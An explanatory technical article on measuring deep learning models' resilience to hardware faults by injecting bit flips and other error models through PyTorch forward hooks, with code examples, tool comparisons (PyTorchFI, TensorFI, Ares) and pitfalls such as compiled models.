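# Software fault injection with forward hooks for measuring the resilience of deep learning models

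## Why are faults injected into neural networks, and what is measured?

Fault injection is the deliberate corruption of a running system to see how it responds. Engineers first used it on processors and control software, and later on neural networks. There, it is used to estimate how likely a model's answer is to change if the hardware gets a number wrong while the model is running. Simulating the hardware error in software is an inexpensive way to do this. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks, lets a programmer attach a *forward hook* to a layer. The hook is a function that PyTorch calls once the layer has computed its output, and it may replace that output. A hook that flips one bit of the output imitates a fault in the chip. The experimenter repeats this a few thousand times and compares each answer with the one from a clean run (the same model and input without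 a fault). The share of answers that changed is an estimate of how likely such a fault is to change the model's answer.

### Layers, weights and stored numbers

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers x₁, x₂, … and computes each of its outputs as

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The model learns the weights w and the offset b in training and reuses them for every input. The outputs y, called activations (or often neurons in the fault-injection literature), change with the input and become the inputs of the next layer. A common choice for the function f is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves other sums unchanged. In an image classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Almost all of the arithmetic is multiplication and addition, which the chip does in circuits called multiply-accumulate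 units.

A chip usually holds these numbers in floating-point form, the binary version of scientific notation. In the 32-bit format (FP32), one bit gives the sign s, eight give the exponent e and 23 give the fraction m, and the value is normally (−1)ˢ × 1.m × 2^(e−127). The 16-bit format FP16 has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. Bfloat16, common in training language models, has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. A chip can instead use scaled integers, storing each number as a whole number between −128 and 127 that is multiplied by a scale shared across a group to give roughly the real value. The damage from a flipped bit depends heavily on its position. In FP32, flipping the top exponent bit can multiply a number by 2¹²⁸, while flipping the last fraction bit changes it by about one part in ten million.

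### How hardware gets a number wrong

Neutrons from cosmic rays constantly reach the ground. When one strikes a chip, it can flip a bit in memory or cause a brief current spike in a logic circuit, which becomes an error if a register captures it (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, 2022). These transient faults, or soft errors, usually leave the chip unharmed, and the next calculation comes out right.

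A permanent fault is a lasting defect caused by manufacturing or wear, such as a wire that always carries a 1. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 graphics processors (GPUs) that had produced wrong results in ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment caught a quarter of the defects, but 40% appeared only after about a year of use. The vendor's analysis pointed to electrical stress that slowly shifts the resistance of the arithmetic circuits.

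Errors from a permanent hardware defect can be rare. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty GPU and saw only three distinct wrong outcomes. The correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a value near zero, a large number with the opposite sign, or infinity.

Large chips commonly use error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores a few check bits beside each word of data. A standard scheme repairs any single flipped bit in a word and detects, but cannot repair, two flipped bits. This protects stored data but cannot correct a sum that was wrong before it was stored. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes how this happens in Nvidia's Hopper GPUs. A strike on the multiply-accumulate logic flips a bit of the running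 sum, no check detects the error, and the chip writes the wrong sum to ECC memory, which preserves it.

Google tested one of its TPU accelerators in a proton beam and reported the error rates in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025). The logic and the small on-chip memory mostly produced silent errors, about one per 14 to 20 rad of radiation dose. The main memory, which is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), produced errors that ECC detected but could not repair, about one per 44 rad, and these halted the test.

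ECC can also miss errors in the memory it protects. Zheng and colleagues ruled out memory as a source of the silent errors they studied, but Lei and colleagues, at the same company, traced one incident to HBM. A single bit of a 32-bit value had changed between writing and reading, which ECC should have corrected, and no alarm went off. Errors that ECC detects but cannot correct can interrupt training. *RangeGuard* (2026) cites 72 interruptions from such errors in HBM during 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs.

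### How often it happens

The best recent figure for silent data corruption (SDC), a wrong result without a crash or warning, comes from Lei and colleagues, who monitored ByteDance's training of language models. Their detector identified 18 incidents on 13 GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours. Only three led to a visible training failure. The 18 incidents amount to about one per two million GPU-hours, so a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one roughly every eight days. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues quote Google's estimate of one event every week or two for its Gemini training.

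The agreement is loose because the chips and detection methods differ. ByteDance's rate also fell during the study, from 13 incidents in the first half to five in the second, as engineers removed the bad GPUs. However, the true count may be higher, because the detector checked only a sample of some operations.

Lei and colleagues could reproduce every incident they found on the same GPU, and they attribute all of them to permanent faults. Meta (2025) puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, far above the rate of soft errors from cosmic rays. These findings fit somewhat poorly with fault injection, which very often imitates a single transient bit flip. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, writing about cars and aircraft, treat radiation as the dominant source of errors in commercial devices. Heavily used GPUs in a cluster may fail differently from the processor in a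 car, but the data-centre evidence is newer and comes from actual incidents.

### What becomes of a fault

Incidents occur once per two million GPU-hours, too rarely for researchers to find a model's weak layers by waiting. They therefore inject faults themselves and track the effects. A fault does not always lead to a failure, which *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) defines as a departure from correct service.

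Suppose a particle flips one bit in the 32-bit sum behind a single activation in an image classifier that runs on eight-bit integers. If the correct and corrupted sums are both negative, ReLU turns both into zero and the fault is *masked*, meaning the final output is the same as in the clean run. If the activation does come out wrong, the next layer multiplies it by its weights and adds the products to many correct terms, so the error spreads and may also fade. If the class scores end up slightly wrong but nothing crashes, the result is silent data corruption. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues call this tolerable as long as the top class stays the same. If another class now has the highest score, the corruption is *critical*. In their neutron-beam tests of image models, up to 61% of errors were critical.

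A fault may also crash the program, hang it, or cause an error that the hardware reports but cannot repair. Each of these counts as a *detected unrecoverable error* (DUE), although some authors, including Zheng and colleagues, list crashes separately. The Open Compute Project, an industry group, has a further class for faults that the hardware corrected. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), by Tung, Huang and colleagues, follows the group's scheme.

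A fault can cause a crash some time after it occurs. Zheng and colleagues describe an example in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks. A silent error in the step that assigns the pieces left two arrays with mismatched sizes, and the program crashed later, in code that was correct. Engineers who see such a crash naturally look for a software bug.

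Silent data corruptions (SDCs) and detected unrecoverable errors (DUEs) need separate counts because they need different remedies. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) makes this point with a beam test of a small image-classification system. The test produced seven interruptions of the Linux system, which an operator would notice, and one episode in which the system kept running but repeatedly returned the same class.

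### Resilience, accuracy and robustness

What an injection experiment estimates is a conditional probability, P(wrong outcome | fault). This is the measure of a model's resilience, and the lower it is, the more resilient the model. If k out of n injections change the model's decision, the estimate for critical corruption is k/n. How often faults occur is a separate matter, and a failure rate needs both:

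critical failures per hour = faults per hour × P(critical | fault)

If a device suffers one fault in 10,000 hours and 1% of its faults are critical, a fault causes it to make a wrong decision about once in a million hours. Fault injection measures only the 1%. That figure depends on which faults the researcher injects and how often each kind is injected, and Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues warn that the choice of faults can make the result unrealistic.

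A model can be accurate without being resilient. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) tested ResNet50, a convolutional network, and DeiT-S, a vision transformer, which both classify about 80% of test photographs correctly. Faults in software variables changed the answer in 0.97% of trials for ResNet50 and 9.02% for DeiT-S. Each answer is compared with the one from a fault-free run, not with the true label, so a fault counts as critical even if it changes a wrong answer to another wrong answer or to the right one.

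Robustness, by contrast, usually means coping with unusual inputs, such as blurred photographs or inputs altered by an attacker, when the arithmetic is correct.

### From the particle beam to the tensor

Researchers can inject faults at any level from the silicon up to tensors, the arrays of numbers that PyTorch handles. Trials at higher levels need far fewer resources, but the faults are less realistic.

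| Level | Where the fault enters | What stays out of view or reach |
|---|---|---|
| Particle beam | Anywhere in the irradiated chip | Where the particle struck and how the error spread |
| RTL simulation | Registers and signals in a model of the chip's logic | Natural fault rates; whole large models, because of the cost |
| Instructions | Registers and results of machine instructions | Schedulers and other circuits that programs cannot address |
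| Application tensors | Weights and activations | How the chip divides up the work, and masking inside the hardware |

A neutron beam can deliver many years' worth of natural radiation exposure in a short test. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues exposed GPUs to about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with about 13 per hour at sea level. Their tests covered the equivalent of more than 380,000 years of ordinary operation. They kept errors below one per thousand program runs so that two faults would rarely occur in the same run. Beam time is scarce, though. The tests in *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) used a single GPU for a little over fifteen hours, which left wide error bars.

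Register-transfer-level (RTL) simulation reproduces a chip's registers and logic cycle by cycle. It lets researchers choose exactly which bit flips and when, but it is slow. When Tonetto and colleagues simulated a full chip, one pass through the first layer of ResNet50 took between 29 minutes and more than six hours, depending on the size of the chip's multiplier array. *Thales* (2022) tried every possible flip in one small convolution layer, which took 2.6 billion simulations and 216,000 CPU-hours. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) estimates that a full sweep of a network at a particle-physics experiment, with one fault per run, would take about 488 days. The study instead injected faults at a faster rate and measured only the relative failure rates of the network's components. More detailed simulations model individual logic gates. Tung and colleagues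 used over three million simulator-hours to simulate 63 small test programs at this level, none of them a complete neural network.

Simulators of a chip's microarchitecture (its larger functional blocks) work at a level between RTL and instructions. They too are extremely slow, according to *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions* (2024). Instruction-level tools can avoid simulation by running the program on a real processor and corrupting the result of a chosen instruction. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues did this with NVBitFI, an injector for Nvidia GPUs, making 2,000 injections into the object detector YOLOv3 for each type of fault. Tonetto and colleagues reported an average slowdown of 68% for LLTFI, another tool at about this level.

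Application-level injection changes tensors directly, through a hook or by overwriting a weight. Tonetto and colleagues used this method to inject 500 faults per layer and input, which took less than ten hours per model on average. The resulting vulnerability estimates were on average 5.3 times those from the same group's register-transfer-level (RTL) injections, because software injection leaves out the faults that the hardware would have masked.

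Tools for this level appeared between 2018 and 2020, when many models had become too large for hardware simulation to be practical. A model with ten million 16-bit weights has 160 million bits where a fault could occur, and Gräfe, Sha and colleagues (2023), in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models*, consider hardware simulation impractical for large campaigns on models beyond that size. By then researchers also built most of their models in a few common frameworks, so a tool written for one framework could work with many models without any description of a chip. Ares came out in 2018, TensorFI was written for Google's framework TensorFlow, and PyTorchFI followed in 2020, injecting faults through PyTorch's hooks. According to *MRFI* (2023), PyTorchFI made the extra time for a single injection negligible. Researchers have since moved from image classifiers to language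 models. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) injected faults into agents, in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools and reading the results.

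## How does a forward hook corrupt a running model?

### What happens when PyTorch runs a layer

PyTorch builds a network out of *modules*, Python objects that each hold a layer's weights and a `forward` function that does the layer's arithmetic. Modules can contain other modules, so the whole network is also a module, and each layer inside it has an address such as `net.l0`. According to PyTorch's guide *Modules* (2026), programmers can attach hooks even to modules that someone else wrote. A researcher can therefore download a trained model and inject faults into it without editing its code.

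When a program runs a layer with a line such as `y = layer(x)`, PyTorch does four things in order:

1. It calls each of the layer's forward pre-hooks with the module and its input. If a pre-hook returns a value, that value becomes the input.
2. It calls `forward`, which computes the output from the input and the weights.
3. It calls each of the layer's forward hooks with the module, the input and the output. If a hook returns a value, that value becomes the output. If the hook returns nothing, the output stays as it is.
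4. It hands the output back to the code that called the layer, which usually passes it to the next layer.

A forward hook has the signature `hook(module, input, output) -> None or modified output`, as given in PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*. If the hook returns a modified output, later layers compute with it exactly as they would with the original. The cited page covers global hooks, which run for every module in the program, before any hooks on a particular layer. PyTorch recommends global hooks only for debugging and profiling, and fault injection normally needs only a hook on one layer.

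A forward hook also receives the layer's input, but editing it there does not change the layer's output because the hook runs after `forward`, according to an older edition of the same PyTorch page. The edit can still corrupt a later computation. In a residual network such as ResNet50, a *skip connection* adds a block's input to the block's result. If a forward hook overwrites this input in place, the layer's own output stays correct but the later sum is corrupted.

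To corrupt a layer's input, the experimenter needs a pre-hook. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.module* gives its signature as `hook(module, input) -> None or modified input`. If the pre-hook returns an altered copy, the error enters only that layer, and a skip connection from the same tensor still carries the correct values. This resembles a fault in a local buffer that feeds one calculation. A forward hook on the layer that produced the tensor changes the value for every layer that reads it, which resembles a fault in the stored result.

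### Flipping one bit

The following code flips one bit of one activation in ResNet50. It assumes that `images` is a batch of photographs in the model's input format.

```python
import torch
from torchvision.models import resnet50, ResNet50_Weights

model = resnet50(weights=ResNet50_Weights.DEFAULT).eval()
layer = model.layer2[0].conv1      # the convolution to corrupt
site = (0, 5, 10, 10)              # image, feature map, row, column
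bit = 30                           # top exponent bit in FP32

def flip(module, inputs, output):
    corrupted = output.clone()             # work on a copy
    bits = corrupted.view(torch.int32)     # same memory, read as integers
    bits[site] ^= 1 << bit                 # flip the chosen bit
    return corrupted                       # this replaces the output

with torch.no_grad():
    clean = model(images).argmax(dim=1)    # clean run
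    handle = layer.register_forward_hook(flip)
    try:
        faulty = model(images).argmax(dim=1)
    finally:
        handle.remove()                    # detach the hook

changed = clean != faulty                  # True where the answer changed
```

Python's exclusive-or operator `^` flips bits only in integers, so the hook has PyTorch read the same 32 bits as an integer, without rounding or converting the value. The flip turns an activation of 0.5 into 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. For a model in a 16-bit format, the hook must use `torch.int16` and a lower bit number. With `torch.int32`, PyTorch would treat two neighbouring activations as one integer, and the flip would land in the wrong place or fail with an error.

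The call to `eval()` prevents a fault in one photograph from affecting the others. Modules start in training mode, in which ResNet50's normalisation layers compute averages over the whole batch. In evaluation mode the model processes each photograph independently, so only the first answer can change here.

The choice of module also affects the result. In ResNet50, a normalisation layer and a ReLU follow this convolution, and the ReLU may mask the fault. A hook on the ReLU's output injects the error after any such masking, so the same bit flip may look more dangerous. Two studies may both report "activation faults" but inject them on different sides of the ReLU, in which case their rates are not directly comparable.

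### PyTorchFI

A study of a whole network needs thousands of such injections at sites throughout the model. PyTorchFI (Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020) handles the bookkeeping, and later tools work in much the same way. The user first gives PyTorchFI the model and the height and width of its input images. The tool then runs one *dummy inference*, a single pass used only to record the number of layers and the sizes of their filters and feature maps (the grids of activations that individual filters produce). PyTorchFI can use these sizes to reject a site that does not exist in the model and report the reason to the user.

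Next the user picks an error model and a site, which consists of a layer, a feature map and a position within that map. PyTorchFI comes with several error models, including a random value, a zero and a single bit flip, and users can write their own. The tool adds the site to a list. During the run, its forward hook goes through the list at every layer and corrupts the matching positions.

Because the hook works from a list, it can inject one fault or many in a single pass. Mahmoud and colleagues put one random value into each layer of the object detector YOLOv3 as it processed a photograph of a car and a truck, and the detector reported many objects that were not there. In a batch, the user can choose the same site for every image or a different one for each. With different sites, the user can run 64 separate trials in a single pass over 64 images, which saves a lot of time on a GPU.

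The 2020 version attached its hooks only to convolutions, which account for most of the arithmetic in the image classifiers of the time. A vision transformer such as DeiT-S normally has just one convolution, at its input, so a tool with this restriction would leave nearly all of the model untested.

Mahmoud and colleagues considered two other designs before choosing hooks. The first was to insert a layer after every convolution to corrupt its output. This is the simplest to implement, but users would have to rebuild each network, which is laborious if the network is deep or has unusual layers. The second was to change PyTorch's source code so that the convolution routine produced the error. PyTorch has separate routines for CPUs, GPUs and other hardware, so this could have required a patch for each, and the patches would have needed updating for new releases. Hooks are part of PyTorch's public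 interface, and the same hook works on any of these devices.

The group measured the overhead of injection on 19 pretrained networks, using an AMD server processor and an Nvidia Titan Xp GPU. Each trial replaced one randomly chosen activation with a random number between −1 and 1, and the group averaged the running time over 1,000 trials per network. Most runs took less than 0.2 seconds, and the times with and without injection differed by less than 10 milliseconds on every network. Results were similar for batches of up to 512 images.

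The ten-millisecond limit does not by itself show that the overhead is negligible, because a small network may need only a few milliseconds per image. A training experiment in the same paper gives a better idea of the relative overhead. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 twice, once normally and once with a random value injected into every layer on each forward pass. Normal training took 2 hours, 8 minutes and 33 seconds, and training with injections took 24 seconds longer (0.3%). The injections also made the trained model somewhat more resilient. Of 24 million later faults, 7,701 changed its answer, compared with 10,543 for the normally trained model. Its accuracy was 95.34%, compared with 95.50% for the normally trained model.

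These timings cover simple error models. PyTorch adds almost no time when it calls a hook, but the hook's own code also takes time to run. A hook that copies a large tensor, as in the example above, or loops over thousands of sites in Python will take longer.

### Faults in weights

Weights are in memory before the model runs, so an experimenter can corrupt them without a hook. PyTorchFI overwrites the chosen weight and then runs the model as usual, which adds no time to the run itself. For the ResNet50 layer above, the code is short:

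```python
bits = layer.weight.data.view(torch.int32)
bits[5, 0, 0, 0] ^= 1 << 30                # corrupt one weight
with torch.no_grad():
    faulty = model(images).argmax(dim=1)
bits[5, 0, 0, 0] ^= 1 << 30                # flip it back
```

One wrong weight affects far more numbers than one wrong activation because a convolution reuses each weight at every position in the image. The convolution in this example produces feature maps of 56 by 56 activations from a standard photograph, so the flipped weight contributes to all 3,136 activations in one feature map for every photograph in the batch.

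The last line of the code is essential because a corrupted weight stays in the model after the run ends. Activation faults don't persist, since PyTorch recomputes activations in every run. If an experimenter injects 1,000 weight faults without repairing them, the final trial runs on a model with about 1,000 wrong weights. The outcomes then no longer estimate the effect of a single fault, and any later run meant to be fault-free is also wrong.

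Flipping the same bit twice restores the weight exactly. Other error models, such as setting the weight to zero, destroy the original value, so the code has to save it first. In PyTorch, `old = layer.weight.data[site]` only creates a second name for the same memory, so `old` contains the corrupted value after the injection. Adding `.clone()` makes a copy.

Reloading all the weights from a saved file also works, but it is slower and can miss faults in the *buffers* that some modules hold. Buffers are stored numbers that the model does not learn by gradient descent, such as the running averages in normalisation layers. According to PyTorch's guide, only persistent buffers are saved with the weights, so reloading the file does not remove a fault from a non-persistent buffer.

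A pre-hook is useful when a weight should be wrong for only part of a run. A language model runs each layer again for every piece of text (*token*) it generates. For example, a particle might corrupt the copy of a weight that the chip is using for one token, while the original in memory remains correct. To imitate this, a pre-hook can alter the weight just before the layer processes that token, and a forward hook on the same layer can restore it immediately afterwards. If the programmer registers the forward hook with `always_call=True`, PyTorch runs it even if the layer stops with an error, so the weight does not stay corrupted.

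Some models also use one weight tensor in two places. Many language models use the same table to turn input tokens into vectors and to score possible next tokens at the output, so a fault in that table affects both steps. This is realistic if the hardware stores the table only once, but an experimenter who attributes the fault to a single layer will misread the result.

### Ares and TensorFI

Earlier tools had to work without PyTorch's hooks. Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) built *Ares* for the Keras framework. It corrupts weights much as PyTorchFI does, by changing the saved values before the run. To corrupt activations, the researchers had to change how Keras computes a network and add operations that alter the values. These operations run on the GPU, and the slowdown stayed below 3.5 times.

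Reagen and colleagues also checked Ares against a real chip. They lowered the supply voltage of the memory holding a small digit classifier's weights, which caused bits to flip, and then injected flips at the same rate in software. The classification error in software differed from the chip's by 12% on average. The test covered only weights, in a three-layer network. Pyne, Pentecost and colleagues later rebuilt Ares on PyTorch and extended it to faults during training (*Quantifying the impact of data encoding on DNN fault tolerance*, 2020).

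Injecting faults is harder in TensorFlow 1 because Python code cannot run between two operations. The program first builds a graph of operations, which it cannot change afterwards, and the framework then executes the graph in compiled C++ code. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) therefore copies the entire graph and replaces each operation in the copy with a Python version that can inject a fault. The program uses the original graph for clean runs and the copy for faulty ones.

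This works with any TensorFlow 1 model, but the Python versions are slow. Injecting faults made runs 21 to 131 times longer. For ResNet-18, 50 predictions took 2.7 seconds in the original program and 300 seconds with a fault injected into each.

TensorFlow 2 executes operations immediately and organises models into Keras layers, so the second version of TensorFI did not need the copied graph. It reads and changes the layers' values through Keras (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *Fault Injection for TensorFlow Applications*), and it can also corrupt weights. It was more than twice as fast as the first version for similar faults, but it handled only models whose layers form a simple chain, which excludes networks with skip connections. An extension, *TENSORFI plus*, removed that restriction, with an overhead of 7.62 times.

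The groups tested different models on different machines, so these figures are not a precise ranking of the tools. Still, the gap between an overhead of 0.3% in PyTorchFI's training test and a factor of 21 or more in the first TensorFI is too large to come from the machines alone. With a hook, PyTorch's fast native code still does all the arithmetic, and Python changes only the values at the fault site.

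### When a hook fails without warning

Many mistakes with hooks raise no error. The model runs and gives its usual answer, and the experimenter records a masked fault although no fault was injected. This makes the model look more resilient than it is. A simple precaution is to have the hook count its calls and log the value before and after each injection.

Calling `layer.forward(x)` instead of `layer(x)` skips the hooks on that layer. PyTorch runs them in a surrounding function, `__call__`, which then calls `forward`, according to a reply in the forum thread *Is model.forward(x) the same as model.__call__(x)?*. Hooks on any layers inside it still run if `forward` calls those layers normally. A hook on the output layer of PyTorch's own attention module, `nn.MultiheadAttention`, never runs because the module reads that layer's weights directly instead of calling the layer.

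Other operations have no module. A programmer can write ReLU as a module or as a plain function call, `F.relu(x)`, inside `forward`, and a hook can attach only to the module. The addition at the end of a skip connection usually has no module either. To corrupt the result of such an operation, the experimenter has to put a pre-hook on the next module that takes it as input, or rewrite the model.

PyTorch always wraps a module's inputs in a tuple, even if there is only one, but passes the output to the hook exactly as `forward` returned it. Most layers return a single tensor, but recurrent layers and many transformer blocks return a tuple, for example the activations together with some stored state. The hook must then extract the target tensor, corrupt it, and return a complete tuple.

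If the hook returns only the tensor, the model may crash, which exposes the mistake, or it may keep running with the wrong data. Code that expects a tuple often takes its first item with `[0]`, but on a tensor `[0]` selects the first example in the batch. The experimenter may then blame the bit flip for the resulting change in the answer.

Pre-hooks can also miss their target because PyTorch, by default, gives hooks only the positional arguments of a call. If a model passes its activations by name, as in `block(hidden_states=x)`, the pre-hook receives an empty tuple. Registering the hook with `with_kwargs=True` solves this, but the hook then needs an extra parameter for the named arguments.

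A hook can also run more often than intended, because PyTorch calls it every time the module computes an output. In the standard ResNet50 code, each block uses a single ReLU module three times, so a hook on that module injects three faults per image. A language model makes about 200 passes through every layer to write a 200-token answer, so a hook that always flips the same bit behaves more like a permanent fault than a transient one.

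To imitate a single transient fault, the hook has to count its calls and act on only one of them. TensorFI has a `SkipCount` setting for this, which leaves the first n uses of an operation untouched. The experimenter should also check that the site exists at the chosen call. Language models usually process the whole prompt in the first pass and then one token at a time, so the tensors in later passes are much shorter.

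### Compiled models

Compilation brings back part of the difficulty that TensorFlow 1 posed. PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, translates a model into faster code the first time the model runs. Jain (2025) explains in *Inside torch.compile Guards* that the compiler also stores *guards*, conditions under which the translated code remains valid, such as the shape of the input. PyTorch checks the guards before each run and recompiles the model if one fails.

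By default, no guard covers a layer's own hooks. According to *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023), hooks work if the programmer attaches them before compilation and leaves them alone, but PyTorch does not detect hooks that are added or removed later. The page still gave the same rule after an update in January 2026.

The usual order of an injection experiment causes this problem. If an experimenter compiles a model, performs the clean run and then attaches a hook, PyTorch keeps using the code from the clean run. It never injects the fault, so the model appears perfectly resilient. If the hook is already attached during the first run, the compiled code keeps injecting the fault after the experimenter removes the hook, and the "clean" runs are faulty.

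Setting `torch._dynamo.config.skip_nnmodule_hook_guards` to `False` adds the missing guards, so PyTorch detects changed hooks and recompiles. However, each compilation takes time, and the extra checks slow every run. After eight recompilations of the same function, PyTorch by default stops compiling new versions and falls back to uncompiled execution. A campaign that attaches a new hook for every trial could reach that limit almost immediately.

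The hooks still work after the fallback, but the clean run may have used compiled code while most of the faulty runs did not. Compiled and uncompiled code can round numbers slightly differently, so an experimenter who counts any difference in the output as corruption could also be counting rounding differences.

It may be better to attach one hook before compilation and never remove it. Jain notes that changing an ordinary Python number can force a recompilation, and recommends storing such a number in a tensor instead. A fault injector could likewise store its bit masks in a tensor, which the hook would combine with the layer's output by exclusive-or. The masks would have a 1 wherever a bit should flip, and would be all zeros for a clean run. The experimenter changes only the masks between trials, so clean and faulty runs share the same compiled code.

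Even then, when common modules such as convolutions have hooks, the compiler leaves them out of the translated code and runs them separately, which Constable warns can slow a model considerably. A programmer can also exclude the hook from compilation by marking it with `torch._dynamo.disable`, a solution from the PyTorch forum thread *Hooks, dynamo, and unsupported builtins*. For most campaigns, it is simpler not to compile the model and to accept slower runs.

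## What error models can be attached, and what do they do to a number?

A hook determines where and when an error occurs, and the *error model* is the rule that turns the correct value there into a wrong one. The ResNet50 example used a single bit flip, but a researcher can switch to another rule by changing a line or two of code. Depending on the rule and the number format, an activation of 0.5 can become 0.75, zero, or a number with 39 digits.

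### Flipping one bit of 0.5

In binary scientific notation, 0.5 is 1.0 × 2⁻¹. Floating-point formats add a fixed offset to the exponent so that the stored exponent is never negative. The offset is 15 in FP16, so the chip stores −1 as 14, or 01110. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, and the value becomes 2^(30−15) = 32,768. Bfloat16 and FP32 have eight exponent bits and an offset of 127, so the same flip changes the stored exponent from 126 to 254 and the value to 2¹²⁷.

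| Bit flipped in 0.5 | FP16 | Bfloat16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | 0.002 | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Last exponent bit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | 0.5005 | 0.504 | 0.50000006 |

According to the general rule in *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026), flipping exponent bit j, counting from 0 at the low end, multiplies the value by 2^(2ʲ) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. The top exponent bit has j = 4 in FP16, which gives a factor of 65,536, and j = 7 in the other two formats, which gives a factor of 2¹²⁸. Many weights are much smaller than 0.5, but in FP32 flipping the top bit can still make them very large. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience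 to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) gives the example of 0.002, which becomes 6.8 × 10³⁵. In FP16 it would become about 131.

The effect of a bit flip depends on the original value as well as the bit's position. The stored exponent of 2.0 in FP32 is 128, whose top bit is already 1, so flipping that bit (bit 30) turns 2.0 into zero. Flipping bit 27 shrinks 0.5 to 0.0000076 but raises 2.0 to 131,072. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in one layer of ResNet8, a small image classifier, with 65,536 injections for each of these two bits. For both bits, accuracy hardly changed over some ranges of the original activation and fell sharply over others. An average result for bit 30 therefore depends on which values the layer holds.

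Flipping the top exponent bit of 1.0 turns it into infinity. The stored exponent of 1.0 is 01111 in FP16 and 01111111 in the other two formats, so the flip leaves only ones. Floating-point formats reserve an exponent of all ones for infinity if the fraction is zero, as it is here, and for NaN ("not a number") otherwise. The same flip turns 1.5 into NaN because 1.5 has the same exponent but a nonzero fraction.

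Infinity also becomes NaN if a later layer multiplies it by zero or subtracts another infinity from it, and any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN. PyTorch's `argmax` still returns a class when every score is NaN, so an experimenter who compares only the predicted classes will record ordinary silent corruption. A deployed system could detect a NaN with a simple check, so these cases are worth counting separately.

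### Flipping one bit of an integer

Suppose a chip stores activations as eight-bit integers with a scale of 1/128, so that 0.5 is the integer 64, or 01000000. In two's complement, the usual code for signed integers, the top bit counts for −128. Flipping it gives −64, or −0.5. Flipping the next bit instead gives 0, flipping the one after that gives 0.75, and flipping the last bit gives about 0.508. A single flip changes any value by at most 128 steps of the scale, which is 1.0 here.

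Bacellar and colleagues worked out the expected damage when every bit of a stored weight flips independently with probability p. For a neuron with inputs xᵢ and B-bit integer weights wᵢ, the expected squared error of the sum is

E[(y′ − y)²] = p(1 − p) · (4ᴮ − 1)/3 · Σxᵢ² + p² · (Σxᵢ(1 + 2wᵢ))²

The first term comes from the random scatter of the errors and the second from their average, which is not zero. When p is very small, the first term usually dominates. For eight-bit weights, the first term's middle factor is 21,845 for every weight, and the top bit alone contributes 16,384, or three quarters of it. In floating point, the worst case grows roughly as 2^(2ᴱ) for a format with E exponent bits, excluding infinities and NaNs.

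Integer formats have their own weak point, the scale. The weights in a layer often share one scale, which is a floating-point number, so flipping one of its exponent bits multiplies every weight in the layer by the same factor. This should be rare. If a layer has a million eight-bit weights, a 32-bit scale and an eight-bit *zero-point* (the integer that stands for zero), only about five in every million bits belong to the scale and zero-point. But a campaign that corrupts only weights and activations never tests this case.

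### Other error models

The table applies the common error models to an FP16 activation of 0.5.

| Error model | What 0.5 becomes | Fault it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Single bit flip | 32,768 if the top exponent bit flips | A particle strike on one memory cell or register |
| Adjacent bit flips | 128 if the top two exponent bits flip | One strike that upsets neighbouring cells |
| Stuck at 1 | 32,768 if the top exponent bit sticks | A permanent defect |
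| Stuck at 0 | 0.5 if the top exponent bit sticks | A permanent defect |
| Zero | 0 | A lost result, for example after a fault in control logic |
| Random value | Any number in a chosen range | A fault whose effect on the value is complex or unknown |
| Gaussian noise | A nearby number, such as 0.46 | Many small errors, as in analogue circuits |
| Flips at a given BER | 0.5 in most trials | Scattered upsets, for example in memory at low voltage |

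**Multiple flips.** To imitate upsets in memory, *UniCASE* (Hassan and Rehman, 2026) made 2% of its faults flips of two adjacent bits and 1% flips of three. The rest were single flips, which are most of the upsets seen in practice, although neighbouring cells are more likely to fail together as chips shrink. Flipping more bits doesn't always cause a larger error. In FP16, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 gives 32,768, but flipping the top two gives 128 and flipping the top three gives 8.

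**Stuck bits.** *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (2026) models a permanent fault as a bit forced to 0 or 1 for a whole inference. A hook can force a bit to 1 with a bitwise OR and to 0 with a bitwise AND. Unlike a flip, a stuck bit has no effect on a number whose bit already has that value. Hassan and Rehman found that the weights of three image models cluster around zero and that their top exponent bits hardly vary. A top exponent bit stuck at 0 would therefore do almost no harm to these weights, but one stuck at 1 would ruin them. The hook has to apply the fault on every pass, to every value that would have gone through the defective circuit.

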